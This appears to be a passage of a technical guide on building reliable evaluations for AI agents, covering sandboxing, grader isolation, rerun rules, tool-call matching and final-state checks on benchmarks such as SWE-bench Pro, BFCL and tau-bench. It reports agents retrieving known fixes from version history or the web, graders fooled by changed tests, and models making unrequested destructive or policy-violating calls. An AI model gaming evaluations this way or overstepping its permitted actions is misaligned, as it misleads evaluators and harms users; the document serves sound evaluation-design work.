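Many coding tasks come from real repositories whose maintainers have already fixed the problem. The fix may be in the repository's version history or on a public website, and an agent with a command line can look it up. CAIS found agents using both sources on SWE-bench Pro. The CAIS harness now hides the original history until grading, gives the agent a repository with a single commit, and blocks GitHub's main addresses. CAIS warns that more capable models may find other ways around these restrictions.

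Cursor, which makes coding software, measured how much access to the version history and the internet raises scores on SWE-bench Pro. When it sealed the history and restricted the internet, Claude Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. These drops are far larger than the effect of memory in Anthropic's experiments. Cursor also used an agent to review the trajectories and found that Opus had retrieved the fix, rather than working it out, in 63% of its successful runs. If those runs had all depended on retrieval, Opus's score would have fallen by about 55 points instead of 14. Opus could evidently solve most of these tasks without retrieving the fix, which the original score could not show. Part of the drop may also come from losing legitimate uses of the internet, such as reading documentation.

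Blocking particular websites leaves copies of the answer available on other sites, so it is safer to block everything and allow only what the task needs. *sudo L7* lets agents reach only the model itself. La and colleagues blocked the web entirely and logged 274 attempts to reach the network, all of which failed. The drawback is that the environment must already contain every library a reasonable solution might need.

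The grader needs the same protection. If it runs where the agent has been working, the agent may have changed the tests, the programs that run them or the file that holds the result, deliberately or by accident. Zhang and colleagues report that graders not separated from the agent's workspace have awarded full marks for no work. La and colleagues start a fresh container for grading, bring in the agent's work, and only then add the hidden tests, which replace any test folder the agent left.

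For 88.5% of their task types, Sun and colleagues copy the output off the agent's machine and score it elsewhere. The rest need software that is hard to move, such as design programs, so the scoring script runs on the machine the agent used. They upload the script only after the agent has stopped, which helps, but running it on a clean copy of the machine would be safer.

### Infrastructure faults and reruns

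Some runs fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent. The evaluator needs a rule for these before seeing any results, because it is tempting to look harder for excuses when a favored model fails. A workable set of rules is:

| What happened | What to do |
|---|---|
| The host machine failed, or the model provider had an outage or a usage limit | Rerun |
| The container died below its published memory ceiling | Rerun, and repair the harness |
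| The agent exceeded the published memory ceiling | Grade as it ended |
| The agent reached the time, step or token limit | Grade as it ended |
| A tool returned an error that the task was designed to produce | Carry on, since handling it is part of the task |
| The provider's content filter refused the request | Decide in advance, and report the number |
| The grader crashed | Grade the reference solution; if that crashes too, repair the grader |

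La and colleagues set a good example by rerunning only attempts lost to infrastructure faults or provider usage limits. Every other attempt, including any that ran out of time, kept its original result.

A loose policy inflates scores. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability *p*, and the evaluator mistakes a fraction *f* of its failures for infrastructure faults and reruns each of them once. The expected score is then

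*p* + (1 − *p*) · *f* · *p*.

With *p* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.1, the score rises from 50% to 52.5%, which is enough to change the rankings on many leaderboards. Applying the rule without looking at the verdict prevents this increase.

Benchmarks differ in how they score runs that can't be recovered. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research, counted two runs as failures because the provider had refused them. Sassella and colleagues changed their software to skip questions that a provider's filter blocked. *sudo L7* leaves an attempt out of the score if no rerun produces a valid grade. If 400 of 1,000 attempts pass and 50 are lost, the score is 40.0% when the lost attempts count as failures and 42.1% when they are excluded. Counting refusals as failures makes sense if customers would face the same filter. Faults in the evaluator's own equipment should never count against the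 agent. Sun and colleagues' graders typically return zero when a reference file is missing, which prevents inflated scores but penalizes the agent for the evaluator's fault, so an error message would be better.

Grading the same work twice shows whether the harness adds noise. La and colleagues regraded all 1,210 submissions on fresh machines, and every verdict stayed the same, although 10 of the 11,307 individual test results changed. The submissions ran in a game engine whose timing varies from run to run. The verdicts were stable partly because tests waited for a condition to become true within a time limit instead of checking it at a fixed moment. Regrading doesn't show whether a verdict is correct or whether the agent would solve the same task again. Testing the latter requires running the agent repeatedly.

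## Checking individual tool calls against a reference

For most tasks that need a single round of calls, BFCL compares the calls with a reference instead of running the tools. Patil and colleagues explain that this lets the benchmark cover thousands of functions. In *Switchcraft*, Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026) describe a Microsoft system that picks the cheapest adequate model for each request. They also score most of their data by comparing calls with a reference, partly because many of the tools belong to private services. The comparison also gives the same verdict every time, and Kutschka and Geiger note that it avoids the cost and variance of a model judge.

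### How BFCL compares one call

One BFCL request includes working out the sales tax on a $30.45 purchase in Chicago, Illinois. If a grader compared the text of the model's call with the text of a reference, it would reject a correct call that listed the arguments in a different order. BFCL instead turns the call into an abstract syntax tree, which shows the parts of a piece of code and how they fit together, and leaves out punctuation and spacing. For a tool call the tree is small:

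```
call
├── function: calculate_sales_tax
└── arguments
    ├── purchase_amount: 30.45      (number)
    ├── city: "Chicago"             (text)
    └── state: "Illinois"           (text)
```

The reference has the same shape, except that each argument has a list of accepted values:

```json
{ "calculate_sales_tax": {
    "purchase_amount": [30.45],
    "city": ["Chicago", "CHI"],
    "state": ["Illinois", "IL"] } }
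```

The comparison then takes five steps, and a failure at any of them fails the call:

1. Parse the model's output into a tree. Output that the parser can't read fails here, even if the model chose the right tool.
2. Match the function name. It must be identical, except that a dot and an underscore count as the same character. The *bfcl guide*, an online introduction to the benchmark, explains that some model providers automatically rename `api.search` to `api_search`.
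3. Check the argument names. Every required argument must be there, and an invented one fails the call.
4. Check the types. `purchase_amount="30.45"` fails because the value is text, not a number.
5. Look up each value in its list. "IL" passes and "Indiana" fails.

Listing the accepted values for each argument separately can let through wrong combinations. Suppose a tool records distances, and the right call is either 1 with the unit "km" or 1,000 with the unit "m". The lists `[1, 1000]` and `["km", "m"]` accept both, but they also accept 1,000 km. *ACEBench* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2025), another test of tool use, instead has a pool of candidate answers, and a response must match one of them. If each candidate is a complete call, 1,000 km fails.

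### Several calls at once

The full request is for the tax on purchases in three cities, so the model must make three calls. No call depends on another's result, so they can come in any order. The number of calls must match the reference exactly. *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025), a paper on training models to call functions, reports that one wrong call fails the whole task.

Order matters when one call changes what a later call does. For example, `cd` changes the current folder and `cat` prints a file, so swapping them may print the wrong file or none. For sequences like this, Agarwal and colleagues compare each call with the reference call in the same position.

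These rules are simple enough for a program to apply exactly. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, instead puts BFCL's rules in a prompt and has a model judge apply them. This seems worse than using a program. When Agarwal and colleagues tried a model judge for labeling calls, it often accepted calls whose values were subtly wrong, so they dropped it.

### Tests in which the right response is no call

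In one BFCL task, the user asks for the area of a triangle, but the only available tool calculates body mass index, so the model should not call it. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, a documentation page for an evaluation library, lists 1,124 tasks of this kind among the 5,106 in BFCL V4.

A model that never called any tool would pass all 1,124 tasks that need no call, which make up 22% of the total. Sassella and colleagues point out that unresponsive models can do well on this test because it checks only for the absence of calls. In at least one port of BFCL's grader, a call that the parser can't read also counts as no call, so a garbled attempt to use the wrong tool passes. Evaluators should therefore report this score next to the score on tasks that do need a call. Better still, they can write the tasks in pairs that share the same request but include a suitable tool in only one, and give credit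 only when the model gets both right.

Chen, Hao and colleagues set a stricter test. The model must identify the problem, which may be a missing argument, an incorrectly formatted one, or a request that none of the tools can handle, and it gets no credit for simply making no call. Watt-Tool-8B, a model fine-tuned for tool use, scored 75.6% on their ordinary tasks but only 6.0% on these. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model of the same size, scored lower on the ordinary tasks (46.6%) but higher on these (21.0%), a reversal that a benchmark with only valid requests would have missed.

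### Ways to match arguments

*A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems* (Arora, Avaiya and colleagues, 2026) presents AuditKIT, a library that lets the evaluator choose how strictly to compare arguments. It offers exact, subset and name-only matching, and accepts custom rules, including a version of BFCL's accepted-value lists. Fuzzy matching and running the call are further options.

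| Method | A call matches if | Suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Its arguments equal the reference arguments | Order numbers, amounts, fixed options | Rejects equivalent wording and omitted defaults |
| Accepted values | Each argument is on its list | Values with a few known spellings | Rejects correct values that nobody listed |
| Subset | It contains every reference argument, perhaps with others | Tools with harmless optional settings | Accepts a harmful extra argument |
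| Name only | It uses the same function | Measuring tool choice, or logs without arguments | Accepts any amount, date or recipient |
| Fuzzy | Its text is similar enough to the reference | Messages, titles, search phrases | Accepts a small change that reverses the meaning |
| Run and compare | It returns the same result as the reference call | Calculations and lookups | Different actions may return the same result |

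Subset matching needs particular care with tools that change something. If the shop's `update_address` tool had an optional `set_as_default` argument, an agent could send order B to Elm Street and change the customer's default address in the same call. That call contains every reference argument, so it matches, but it breaks condition 3 of the success criterion.

Running the call is the best way to recognize equivalent calculations. Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a partial port of the benchmark, includes a problem in which a die shows a six 60% of the time and the user wants the chance of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The reference call is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`. A model could instead calculate the chance of exactly 15 rolls that aren't sixes, with `k=15` and `p=0.4`. Exact matching rejects that call, even though both calls return about 0.0013.

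Comparing a call's output with the reference call's output works badly for actions. A tool that cancels orders may return "success" whichever order the agent cancels. The evaluator also needs a working copy of every tool, and live services give different answers on different days. For calls to web services, *Reasoning through Exploration* describes checking that the service responds properly and that the response has the right structure, which is weaker evidence of a correct call than getting the right answer.

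A grader can also use a different method for each argument, as Lu and colleagues do for the number and text of a message.

### Pairing the calls with the references

When the model makes several calls in any order, the grader has to decide which reference to compare each call with. The obvious method is greedy pairing, which takes each call in turn, pairs it with the first unused reference that it fits, and never reconsiders a pair. Arora and colleagues read the scoring code of several tools and found greedy pairing in BFCL and in two evaluation libraries, agentevals and DeepEval.

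Greedy pairing can reject a correct run. Suppose a user needs one room for a team meeting on Monday or Tuesday, and another for an interview on Monday. The booking tool's only argument is the day, and the agent correctly books one room for Monday and one for Tuesday.

| | Reference 1 (team meeting): Monday or Tuesday | Reference 2 (interview): Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Call 1: `book_room("Monday")` | fits | fits |
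| Call 2: `book_room("Tuesday")` | fits | does not fit |

The greedy method pairs call 1 with reference 1. That leaves only reference 2 for call 2, and the two don't match, so the run fails. If the agent had booked Tuesday first, the same method would have passed the run.

AuditKIT uses maximum bipartite matching, which finds the largest possible number of pairs between two groups. When a call fits only references that other calls already hold, the algorithm tries to move those calls elsewhere. Here it moves call 1 to reference 2, which frees reference 1 for call 2. A short version in Python:

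```python
def count_matches(calls, refs, fits):
    holder = {}                          # which call holds each reference
    def place(c, tried):
        for r in range(len(refs)):
            if r not in tried and fits(calls[c], refs[r]):
                tried.add(r)
                if r not in holder or place(holder[r], tried):
                    holder[r] = c
                    return True
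        return False
    return sum(place(c, set()) for c in range(len(calls)))
```

With exact matching and one accepted value per argument, the two methods always find the same number of pairs, because any two calls that match the same reference are identical. The numbers can differ when the grader uses lists of accepted values, subsets or fuzzy matching. Such differences are probably uncommon, but maximum matching takes almost no compute for a few calls.

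### Precision, recall and F1

All-or-nothing scoring treats a run with one wrong call in ten like a run with ten wrong calls. Counting the matched pairs gives more detail. Let *M* be the number of matched pairs, *P* the number of calls the agent made, and *R* the number of reference calls:

precision = *M* / *P*

recall = *M* / *R*

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) = 2*M* / (*P* + *R*)

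Precision falls when the agent makes calls that aren't in the reference, and recall falls when it omits calls that are in the reference. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is high only if both are high. When the reference contains no calls, recall is undefined because its denominator is zero, so the grader needs a separate rule that gives 1 if the agent also made no calls and 0 otherwise.

Arora and colleagues tested a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on BFCL tasks that need several calls to different tools. The average F1 was 0.91, but the model got every call right on only 80% of the tasks.

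F1 does not show how important the missing call was. Suppose the shop in the two-order example also has a tool, `list_orders`, that returns the status of all of a customer's orders. Two agents each make six calls:

| Reference call | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| `find_customer` | made | made |
| `read_order("A")` | made | made |
| `read_order("B")` | **missing** | made |
| `cancel_order("A")` | made | **missing** |
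| `update_address("B")` | made | made |
| Calls not in the reference | `list_orders`, twice | `list_orders`, twice |

Both agents match four of the five reference calls, so both get the same scores:

precision = 4/6 = 0.67

recall = 4/5 = 0.80

F1 = 8/11 = 0.73

Agent 1 saw the status of both orders in the list before changing anything, so it didn't need to read order B separately, and it used the second `list_orders` call to confirm its changes. If it also handled the conversation properly, it did everything the customer and the policy required. Agent 2 never cancelled order A, which was half of the customer's request. The score counts this omission the same as Agent 1's skipped redundant lookup, and all-or-nothing scoring would fail both agents.

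AuditKIT allows a reference to list several valid routes and scores the run against the one that fits best. If a second route for this task is `find_customer`, `list_orders`, `cancel_order` and `update_address`, Agent 1's F1 rises to 0.80, while Agent 2's stays at 0.73. Agent 1 now correctly scores higher, but the gap is small given that it finished the job and Agent 2 left half of it undone. Arora and colleagues describe such best-route scores as optimistic and say that they don't independently show whether the task succeeded. Call scores help locate where an agent departs from the expected route, and some benchmarks use them as partial credit, but checking whether order A is cancelled requires looking at the shop's final database.

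### Correct calls that fail

Agarwal and colleagues rescored GPT-5.3-chat's responses with BFCL's checker and with a more tolerant one of their own. On 2,351 single-turn BFCL tasks, the model's accuracy rose from 84.1% to 86.7%, because their checker accepted 67 calls that BFCL's had rejected and rejected 6 that BFCL's had accepted. Accuracy rose much more on other datasets, from 17.4% to 82.3% on xLAM-60K and from 0% to 53.2% on ConFETTI, a set of 506 conversational turns. These figures measure disagreement between two programs, though Agarwal and colleagues checked theirs with unit tests, a manual review of random entries and a model judge. An evaluator who uses BFCL's checker for new tasks will probably need to adapt it.

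The main causes, with Agarwal and colleagues' examples and fixes, are:

| Cause | Example of a rejected call | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Date format | `1990-05-15T00:00:00`, where the reference ends in `Z` | Convert both to one standard form |
| Omitted default | `limit=50` without `page=0`, though the default page is 0 | Read the default from the tool's description |
| Different wording | "15 June" for "15th June" | Standardize the text, then measure similarity |
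| Order within a list | Keywords "haunted house", "mystery" in reverse order | Ignore the order |
| Nested data | A call identical to the reference, with a type the checker doesn't know | Add the type and compare the nested parts one by one |

Each fix can create false passes if the grader applies it everywhere. The `Z` means Coordinated Universal Time, and a time without it has no stated time zone. Leaving it out makes no difference to a date of birth but could move a meeting by several hours. Ignoring order works for keywords, but for a pair of coordinates it would accept latitude and longitude the wrong way round. A similarity score may well rate "leave it with a neighbor" and "don't leave it with a neighbor" as close enough. Setting the rule for each argument is safer than setting it for the whole benchmark.

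Sometimes the reference is wrong. Agarwal and colleagues corrected 71 of ConFETTI's 506 reference answers. In one, the user asked for a savings account balance, but the reference call used the checking account number, so a grader would have failed the right call and passed the wrong one. They also clarified 86 of the inputs, nearly all because a user had given a date without a year, such as December 25, while the reference required 2023. The evaluator has to put the year in the task, because no checker can make up for its absence.

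Some errors in BFCL don't come from call matching. Vaghasiya and colleagues disagreed with 40 of 200 BFCL V4 verdicts, but the faults they describe come from the benchmark's multi-turn tasks, which it grades mainly by comparing states.

### Wrong calls that pass

In another of Agarwal and colleagues' examples, a user wants to buy 150 shares of a company at the market price. The correct call is:

```
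place_order(order_type="Buy", symbol="OMEG", price=457.23, amount=150)
```

A call with `amount=1500` uses the right function and includes every argument with the right type. A grader that checks only names and types, or only whether the call is valid under the tool's schema, would pass it, even though the call commits the user to ten times as much money as intended. The grader would also pass `order_type="Sell"`.

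A valid call can still be wrong. When Arora and colleagues gave two Qwen2.5 models BFCL tasks with a choice of tools, both made only valid calls, but each got 7% of the tasks wrong. Scorers can catch such errors by comparing values with the reference, and should require an exact match for amounts, account numbers and choices such as "Buy" or "Sell". A tolerance for rounding makes sense for the result of a calculation but not for the number of shares in an order.

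The price needs a different check because the agent is supposed to look it up with `get_stock_info` and pass it to a later call. A reference with 457.23 written into it works only if the simulated tool always returns that price. If the price is live, the grader should compare the argument with the result the lookup returned earlier in the same run. This also catches an agent that skipped the lookup and made up a price, since the log then contains no lookup result.

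## Checking the final state after a series of tool calls

When a task takes several calls, most benchmarks score the final state, because an agent can reach the same result in too many ways to list. In the two-order example, an agent can redirect order B before cancelling order A, recover from a failed call, or ask the customer an extra question, and the shop database should still end up the same. *One Success Isn't Reliability* scores its business tasks this way and lets the agent ask for more clarification than the reference does, as long as it meets the final requirements.

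The grader then needs some way of knowing what the final state should be. BFCL, tau-bench and AppWorld each have a different one.

### BFCL: comparing the state after every turn

BFCL's multi-turn tasks run against simulated services such as a file system, a trading account and a travel agency. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-BENCH*, read the checker's code in the March 2026 release. The grader keeps two copies of the services, both in the same starting state. It executes the model's calls on one copy and the reference calls on the other, and compares them after each of the user's turns. A turn passes if it meets two conditions:

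1. Every public attribute of every service, such as the contents of a folder or the balance of an account, has the same value in both copies.
2. Every result that the reference calls returned in that turn appears somewhere among the results the model has received so far.

The second condition is needed because looking up a stock price changes nothing, so comparing states can't show whether the model did it. EvalScope's *BFCL-v3* notes that redundant steps, such as listing a folder several times, aren't penalized, but a turn that runs past 20 steps fails.

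Because of this second condition, whether an agent passes depends partly on which calls it makes. If BFCL graded the two-order task, an agent that used `list_orders` instead of `read_order` would know the status of both orders but would still fail, because its log would not contain the exact results of the two `read_order` calls.

The first condition also misses some errors, because the grader skips private attributes. The file system's current folder is private, so a model can move to the wrong folder and still pass the turn. The mistake shows up only if a later call depends on the current folder, for instance by creating a file in the wrong place.

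### tau-bench: replaying the reference

The tau-bench series compares databases once, at the end of the conversation. *SpeechGym* (2026), a training environment for voice agents that uses tau2-bench's grader unchanged, describes how the grader gets the expected database: it runs the reference calls in a fresh copy of the environment. For the two-order task, that amounts to:

```python
expected = new_shop()
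for call in reference:                 # the five reference calls
    expected.run(call)
r_db = int(expected.database == agent_shop.database)
```

The agent doesn't have to make these calls, which are only used to compute the expected database. Three of the five just read data, so the expected database depends entirely on `cancel_order` and `update_address`. Replaying the calls, rather than storing a finished database, lets the same code produce details such as the refund in both the expected and actual databases, so nobody has to work them out by hand. The tools must behave identically every time, though, because if the shop gave each refund a random number, even a correct run wouldn't match.

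A replay also can't show whether the reference is right. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of the original benchmark's 50 airline tasks. Some of the discarded tasks had the wrong passenger details in the answer. Others had a reference that cancelled flights the policy forbids cancelling, so an agent that followed the policy would fail those tasks.

Faults in the simulated tools can also affect a check of the final state. Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a reimplementation of the benchmark, notes that the original banking code has no table for one kind of report, so submitting that report saves nothing. Inspect Evals added the table and says that scoring is unaffected, because the same code builds both the agent's database and the reference database. That holds for an agent that submits the report, but in the original, an agent that skipped it would also have a matching database,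 and only a separate check of its calls could catch the omission.

The database comparison is one of the five kinds of check that a tau2-bench task can use. Each check *c* gives a result *r*_c of 0 or 1. If *B* is the set of checks that a task uses, the reward for a run τ is their product:

reward(τ) = ∏ *r*_c(τ), for all *c* in *B*

For a task that checks both the database and the required information in the agent's messages, the score is *r*_DB × *r*_COMM. An agent that makes both changes correctly but never mentions the refund period would score 1 × 0 = 0. Multiplying the checks gives no partial credit, and a single faulty check can fail a correct run.

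The version of the benchmark determines which checks are multiplied together. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) compares v0.2.0, released in October 2025, with the current v1.0.0, the tau3-bench release of March 2026. The banking row comes from Inspect Evals.

| Domain | v0.2.0 | v1.0.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | Database and required information | 112 tasks: database, and statements about the conversation that a model judge assesses; 2 tasks: database only |
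| Airline | Database and required information | Same |
| Telecom | Assertions about the final state; 20 of 114 tasks also check calls | Same |
| Banking | Not included | Most tasks: database; the rest: required calls |

The retail change has a limited effect because only 40 of the 112 tasks have any statements for the judge to assess. The other 72 are presumably scored on the database alone, so an agent could give the customer wrong information about a refund and still pass.

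The new release also changes some of the tasks. EvalScope lists more than 75 fixes, and Sierra credits many of the revisions to outside audits and contributors. Some tasks have new reference calls or new instructions for the simulated customer but keep their old identifiers. Scores from the two releases are therefore not comparable, even on tasks with the same identifier.

### AppWorld: assertions about what changed

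AppWorld simulates nine everyday apps, including a payment service and a music player. Its 750 tasks require the agent to write programs that operate the apps through 457 functions (*When Interfaces Speak*, 2026). According to *ProST* (2025), a task takes an average of 9.8 calls and about 50 lines of code. The benchmark's creators wrote several assertions by hand for each task, and any final database that satisfies all of them passes. This suits tasks with more than one valid outcome.

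*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) describes the tests for one task, in which the agent must send payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The tests check which database tables changed, so a run that also altered an unrelated table would fail. They also check that the agent didn't edit or delete any existing request, and they compare each new request with what its recipient owes.

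But no assertion counts the requests. Abrich took the reference solution, which sends three requests, and repeated the last one, so one coworker received the same request twice. The run passed because the tests look up requests by recipient, and the duplicate replaces the original.

Abrich tried the same edit on 48 tasks, three from each of 16 templates. The repeated call had a further effect in five templates, and the tests missed the duplicate in two of them, the dinner and a task that adds songs to a queue. Adding one assertion to each of those two templates, to count the new records, made the tests reject the duplicates and still pass the correct runs. The original tests had already rejected all 168 runs in which Abrich left something out or changed a value.

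Abrich designed the edits after reading the tests, so these figures don't measure how often the tests miss real agents' mistakes. But agents do make this mistake. In AppWorld's own baseline experiments, agents made the same payment request twice in 29 failed runs.

### The whole state or only the relevant fields

AppWorld's authors have to anticipate unwanted changes, while tau-bench's comparison catches every one that reaches the database. The drawback of comparing everything is that harmless differences also count as failures. Suppose that an agent makes both changes in the two-order example, with one variation. A field check here looks only at order A's status and reason and order B's address, and allows for differences in wording:

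| Variation | Whole state | Relevant fields | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Also changes the customer's default address | Fail | **Pass** | Fail |
| Refunds order A twice | Fail | **Pass** | Fail |
| Writes "48 Elm St." for "48 Elm Street" | **Fail** | Pass | Pass |
| Gives the reason as "doesn't need it any more" | **Fail** | Pass | Pass |
| Adds a note to order B about the new address | **Fail** | Pass | Pass, unless the policy forbids notes |

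The bold verdicts are wrong. Whole-state matching produces false fails here, and the field check produces false passes. Which error is worse depends on the use, but a shop about to let an agent issue refunds should worry more about false passes.

Another weakness of a field check is that an agent that does nothing will pass if the fields already hold the right values at the start. To rule this out, *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) runs its graders, which query only the records a task concerns, once before the agent starts.

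It is possible to combine the two methods by listing everything that differs between the starting and final states and sorting the differences:

```python
def check_changes(start, end, required, ignored):
    changed = fields_that_differ(start, end)    # includes new and deleted records
    done = all(test(end.get(field)) for field, test in required.items())
    extra = changed - set(required) - set(ignored)
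    return done and not extra
```

For the two-order task, `required` would hold a test for each field that should change: A's status, reason and refund, and B's address. The address test can accept "Elm St.", but the refund test should require the exact amount. `ignored` would hold fields such as the time of the last update, and perhaps the notes. Any other difference fails the run, including an unanticipated one such as a changed default address. It's best to keep `ignored` short because the grader doesn't check the fields in it, so a double refund would pass if the refund were listed there.

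*LegacyWorld* (2026), which tests agents on older desktop software, uses this approach for dental patients' records. It accepts only the intended changes to rows and fields, and fails a run if anything else it monitors has changed. *OfficePrism* (2026) is closer to tau-bench. It replays both the agent's calls and the reference calls, then compares the databases. For 104 tasks that involve writing text, it standardizes 24 named text fields before the comparison, and a model judge assesses the wording separately. Order A's cancellation reason could be handled the same way.

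With any method, the grader should report which fields differed, as *One Success Isn't Reliability* does. An evaluator can investigate "Order B: address differs" in seconds but may need an hour to investigate a bare "database mismatch".

Some evaluators have no working copy of the database. In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026), a language model reads the conversation, the calls and their results, and infers what the final state would be. A model judge then compares that with the expected state. The judge agreed with people more than 90% of the time. An inferred state is weaker evidence than a real one, because an error in the inference can hide an error by the agent.

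### An audit of 496 verdicts

In their July 2026 audit, Vaghasiya and colleagues compared the official verdicts of four benchmarks with the judgments of three expert annotators. The annotators reviewed the complete record of each run, including the request, the calls and their results, the changes in state and the final answer, and then settled their disagreements. Their final judgments differed from 92 of the 496 official verdicts (18.5%).

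| Benchmark | How it grades | Tasks | Wrong verdicts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench Retail | Database comparison and checks on the conversation | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | Model judge, factual claims in the answer | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL V4 | Call matching and simulated state | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | Model judge, whole trajectory | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |

Scores on LiveMCPBench, a set of tasks that use MCP tools, also vary widely when the same set-up runs again. Its error rate suggests that replacing a state comparison with a model judge doesn't eliminate false verdicts. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports a similar problem in 2,160 runs of tau2-bench's airline and retail tasks, where a model judge agreed with the benchmark's own scoring only 56.2% of the time. In one run, the agent cancelled a reservation against policy. The conversation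 ended politely and the judge passed the run, but the database comparison failed it.

On tau2-bench, eight of the 11 errors were false fails and three were false passes, so the official score was five tasks, or about 4.5 percentage points, too low. Vaghasiya and colleagues don't give the direction of the errors for the other three benchmarks.

Vaghasiya and colleagues looked more closely at 50 of BFCL's multi-turn tasks, 25 of which BFCL's grader marked as failed. It attributed 20 of these failures to a state mismatch and the other five to a turn in which the model made no call. Some of the mismatches were real failures, in which the agent had left out a required action. Others came from differences unrelated to the task, from punctuation, or from comparing a whole object when only a few of its fields mattered. In some runs the grader stopped at a mismatch that the agent later corrected,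 which is a risk of comparing states after every turn. Vaghasiya and colleagues don't say how many of the 20 were grading errors, so the 80% share shouldn't be read as the grader's error rate.

Two tau2-bench cases show errors in opposite directions. In the first, a user asks the agent to cancel two flight reservations and give the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The two remaining reservations cost $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answers $708. It also makes all five expected calls, and its database matches the expected one. But the communication check searches the agent's messages for "1628", a total that wrongly includes the reservations being cancelled. The check therefore scores zero, and the run fails because its score is the product of the individual check scores.

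The paper lists this case under Retail, although it is about flights. This small error leaves some doubt about which tasks the 9.8% covers.

In the second case, a user wants to return two orders. The agent transfers the user to a human without processing either return, and passes because the expected database has no changes. Vaghasiya and colleagues count this as a false pass that rewards inaction, but they don't explain why the expected database has no changes. If the policy prohibited both returns, the agent was right to leave the orders alone, but an unchanged database can't show whether it should have refused instead of transferring the user.

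The audit also ran only one agent per benchmark: Kimi-K2.6 on tau2-bench and MiniMax-M2.7 on the other three. A grader's error rate depends on the runs it scores, since an agent that takes unusual but valid routes will trigger more false fails, so the differences between the four rates don't come from the graders alone. The three annotators spent 89 hours in total, which is about 10.8 minutes per task, or less than four minutes each if all three read every record. Vaghasiya and colleagues also have an interest in the result, because they use it to promote their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, which is a different system from Zhang and colleagues' Veritas. The two detailed cases are easier to trust than the percentages because anyone can check the arithmetic.

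### Side effects that the final state hides

An agent can reach the right state in a way no user would want. It might delete a file and create it again, or cancel order B by mistake and then restore it. If the shop emails customers about every change, Dana will have received an alarming message, which a comparison of order records won't show. Im cites a study by Rabinovich and colleagues of tau2-bench's airline tasks, in which 8 to 17% of the calls that changed data violated the policy even though the final state was correct.

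CAREFUL-Bench, which Kovalenko and Redchych released in November 2026, measures this kind of behavior on BFCL's multi-turn tasks. They first ran each of the 128 functions in BFCL's simulators and compared the state before and after to see whether the function changed anything and whether repeating it changed anything more. Of the 49 functions that write data, they classified 24 as destructive, meaning the effect can't be undone or reaches someone else, for example by deleting data, moving money or sending a message. Two people and two language models labeled the functions independently, and a function counted as destructive if any of the four labeled it that way.

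The scorer then replays a saved run call by call alongside the reference. A conversation passes the stricter test if it passes BFCL's own check and also contains:

- no destructive call beyond those in the reference for that turn
- no repeat of a write that takes effect a second time, unless the reference repeats it too

The reference solutions themselves pass both rules. Because the scorer works from saved logs and uses no model judge, an evaluator can apply it to old runs at almost no cost. These are some of the results for BFCL's 200 basic multi-turn conversations:

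| Model | BFCL score | Score with the two rules | Unrequested destructive calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 77.0% | 62.5% | 48 |
| xLAM-2-3B | 72.5% | 68.5% | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.5% | 69.0% | 17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.0% | 54.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.0% | 46.5% | 30 |

Llama-xLAM-2-8B, a small model trained specifically for function calling, drops by 14.5 points and loses its lead to Claude Sonnet 5.5. Otherwise the order changes little, and the two scores have a rank correlation of 0.98 across the 11 open models. Unrequested destructive calls were especially common in tasks where BFCL withholds a function the model needs. Models often used a destructive function instead, and xLAM-2-3B made 129 such calls in 200 of these conversations.

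BFCL also penalizes models for asking before they make a destructive call. In 322 of the 734 turns in the basic conversations, the reference solution includes a destructive call, and none of these calls follows a request for confirmation. BFCL's users follow a fixed script and don't answer questions, so a model that asks "Shall I delete it?" instead of making the call fails the turn. By contrast, the shop in the two-order example requires the model to ask for confirmation.

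Kovalenko and Redchych therefore added a simulated user that answers such questions by fixed rules. Claude Haiku 5.5's average over all four types of conversation rose from 49.1% to 53.5%, while most other models gained little or nothing. But Haiku mostly asked for missing details rather than permission, and only 3.8% of its destructive calls came after the simulated user said yes. Of the 712 conversations that required a destructive call, Haiku completed the task and had the user confirm every such call in six, and no other model did this in more than one. Labeling the destructive functions in their descriptions had no measurable effect on any of the eight models tested, but the prompt included no instruction to use the labels.

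The number of violations depends heavily on which calls count as destructive. Haiku made 201 unrequested destructive calls across all four types of conversation under the final classification, but only 70 under the most lenient annotator's. The model rankings and Llama-xLAM-2-8B's drop barely changed, so the comparison between models is more reliable than any single count.

The rules also compare each run with the calls in one reference, so they can penalize a model for reaching the same state by different calls, a problem that state comparison was supposed to solve. Suppose the reference moves a file with `mv`, and a model copies it with `cp` and then deletes the original with `rm`. The file ends up in the same place and the run passes BFCL's state comparison, but CAREFUL-Bench counts the deletion as an unrequested destructive call, even though a user might not mind it. An evaluator who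 adopts these rules should read a sample of the flagged runs before treating them all as careless.

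## Running tests on code, and why correct code can fail

Coding benchmarks score repairs and extensions to a program by running tests on the edited program, since correct code can look quite different from the gold patch. This works well if the tests check what the task requires. But many benchmarks take their tests from a human developer's earlier change, and those tests often also check choices specific to that developer.

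### Fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests

The tasks in SWE-bench and SWE-bench Pro come from the history of real software projects. Typically, a user reports a problem in an issue, a developer proposes a fix in a pull request, often with new tests, and the project's maintainers merge it. The agent receives the repository as it was just before the fix, along with a description of the problem, but never sees the new tests.

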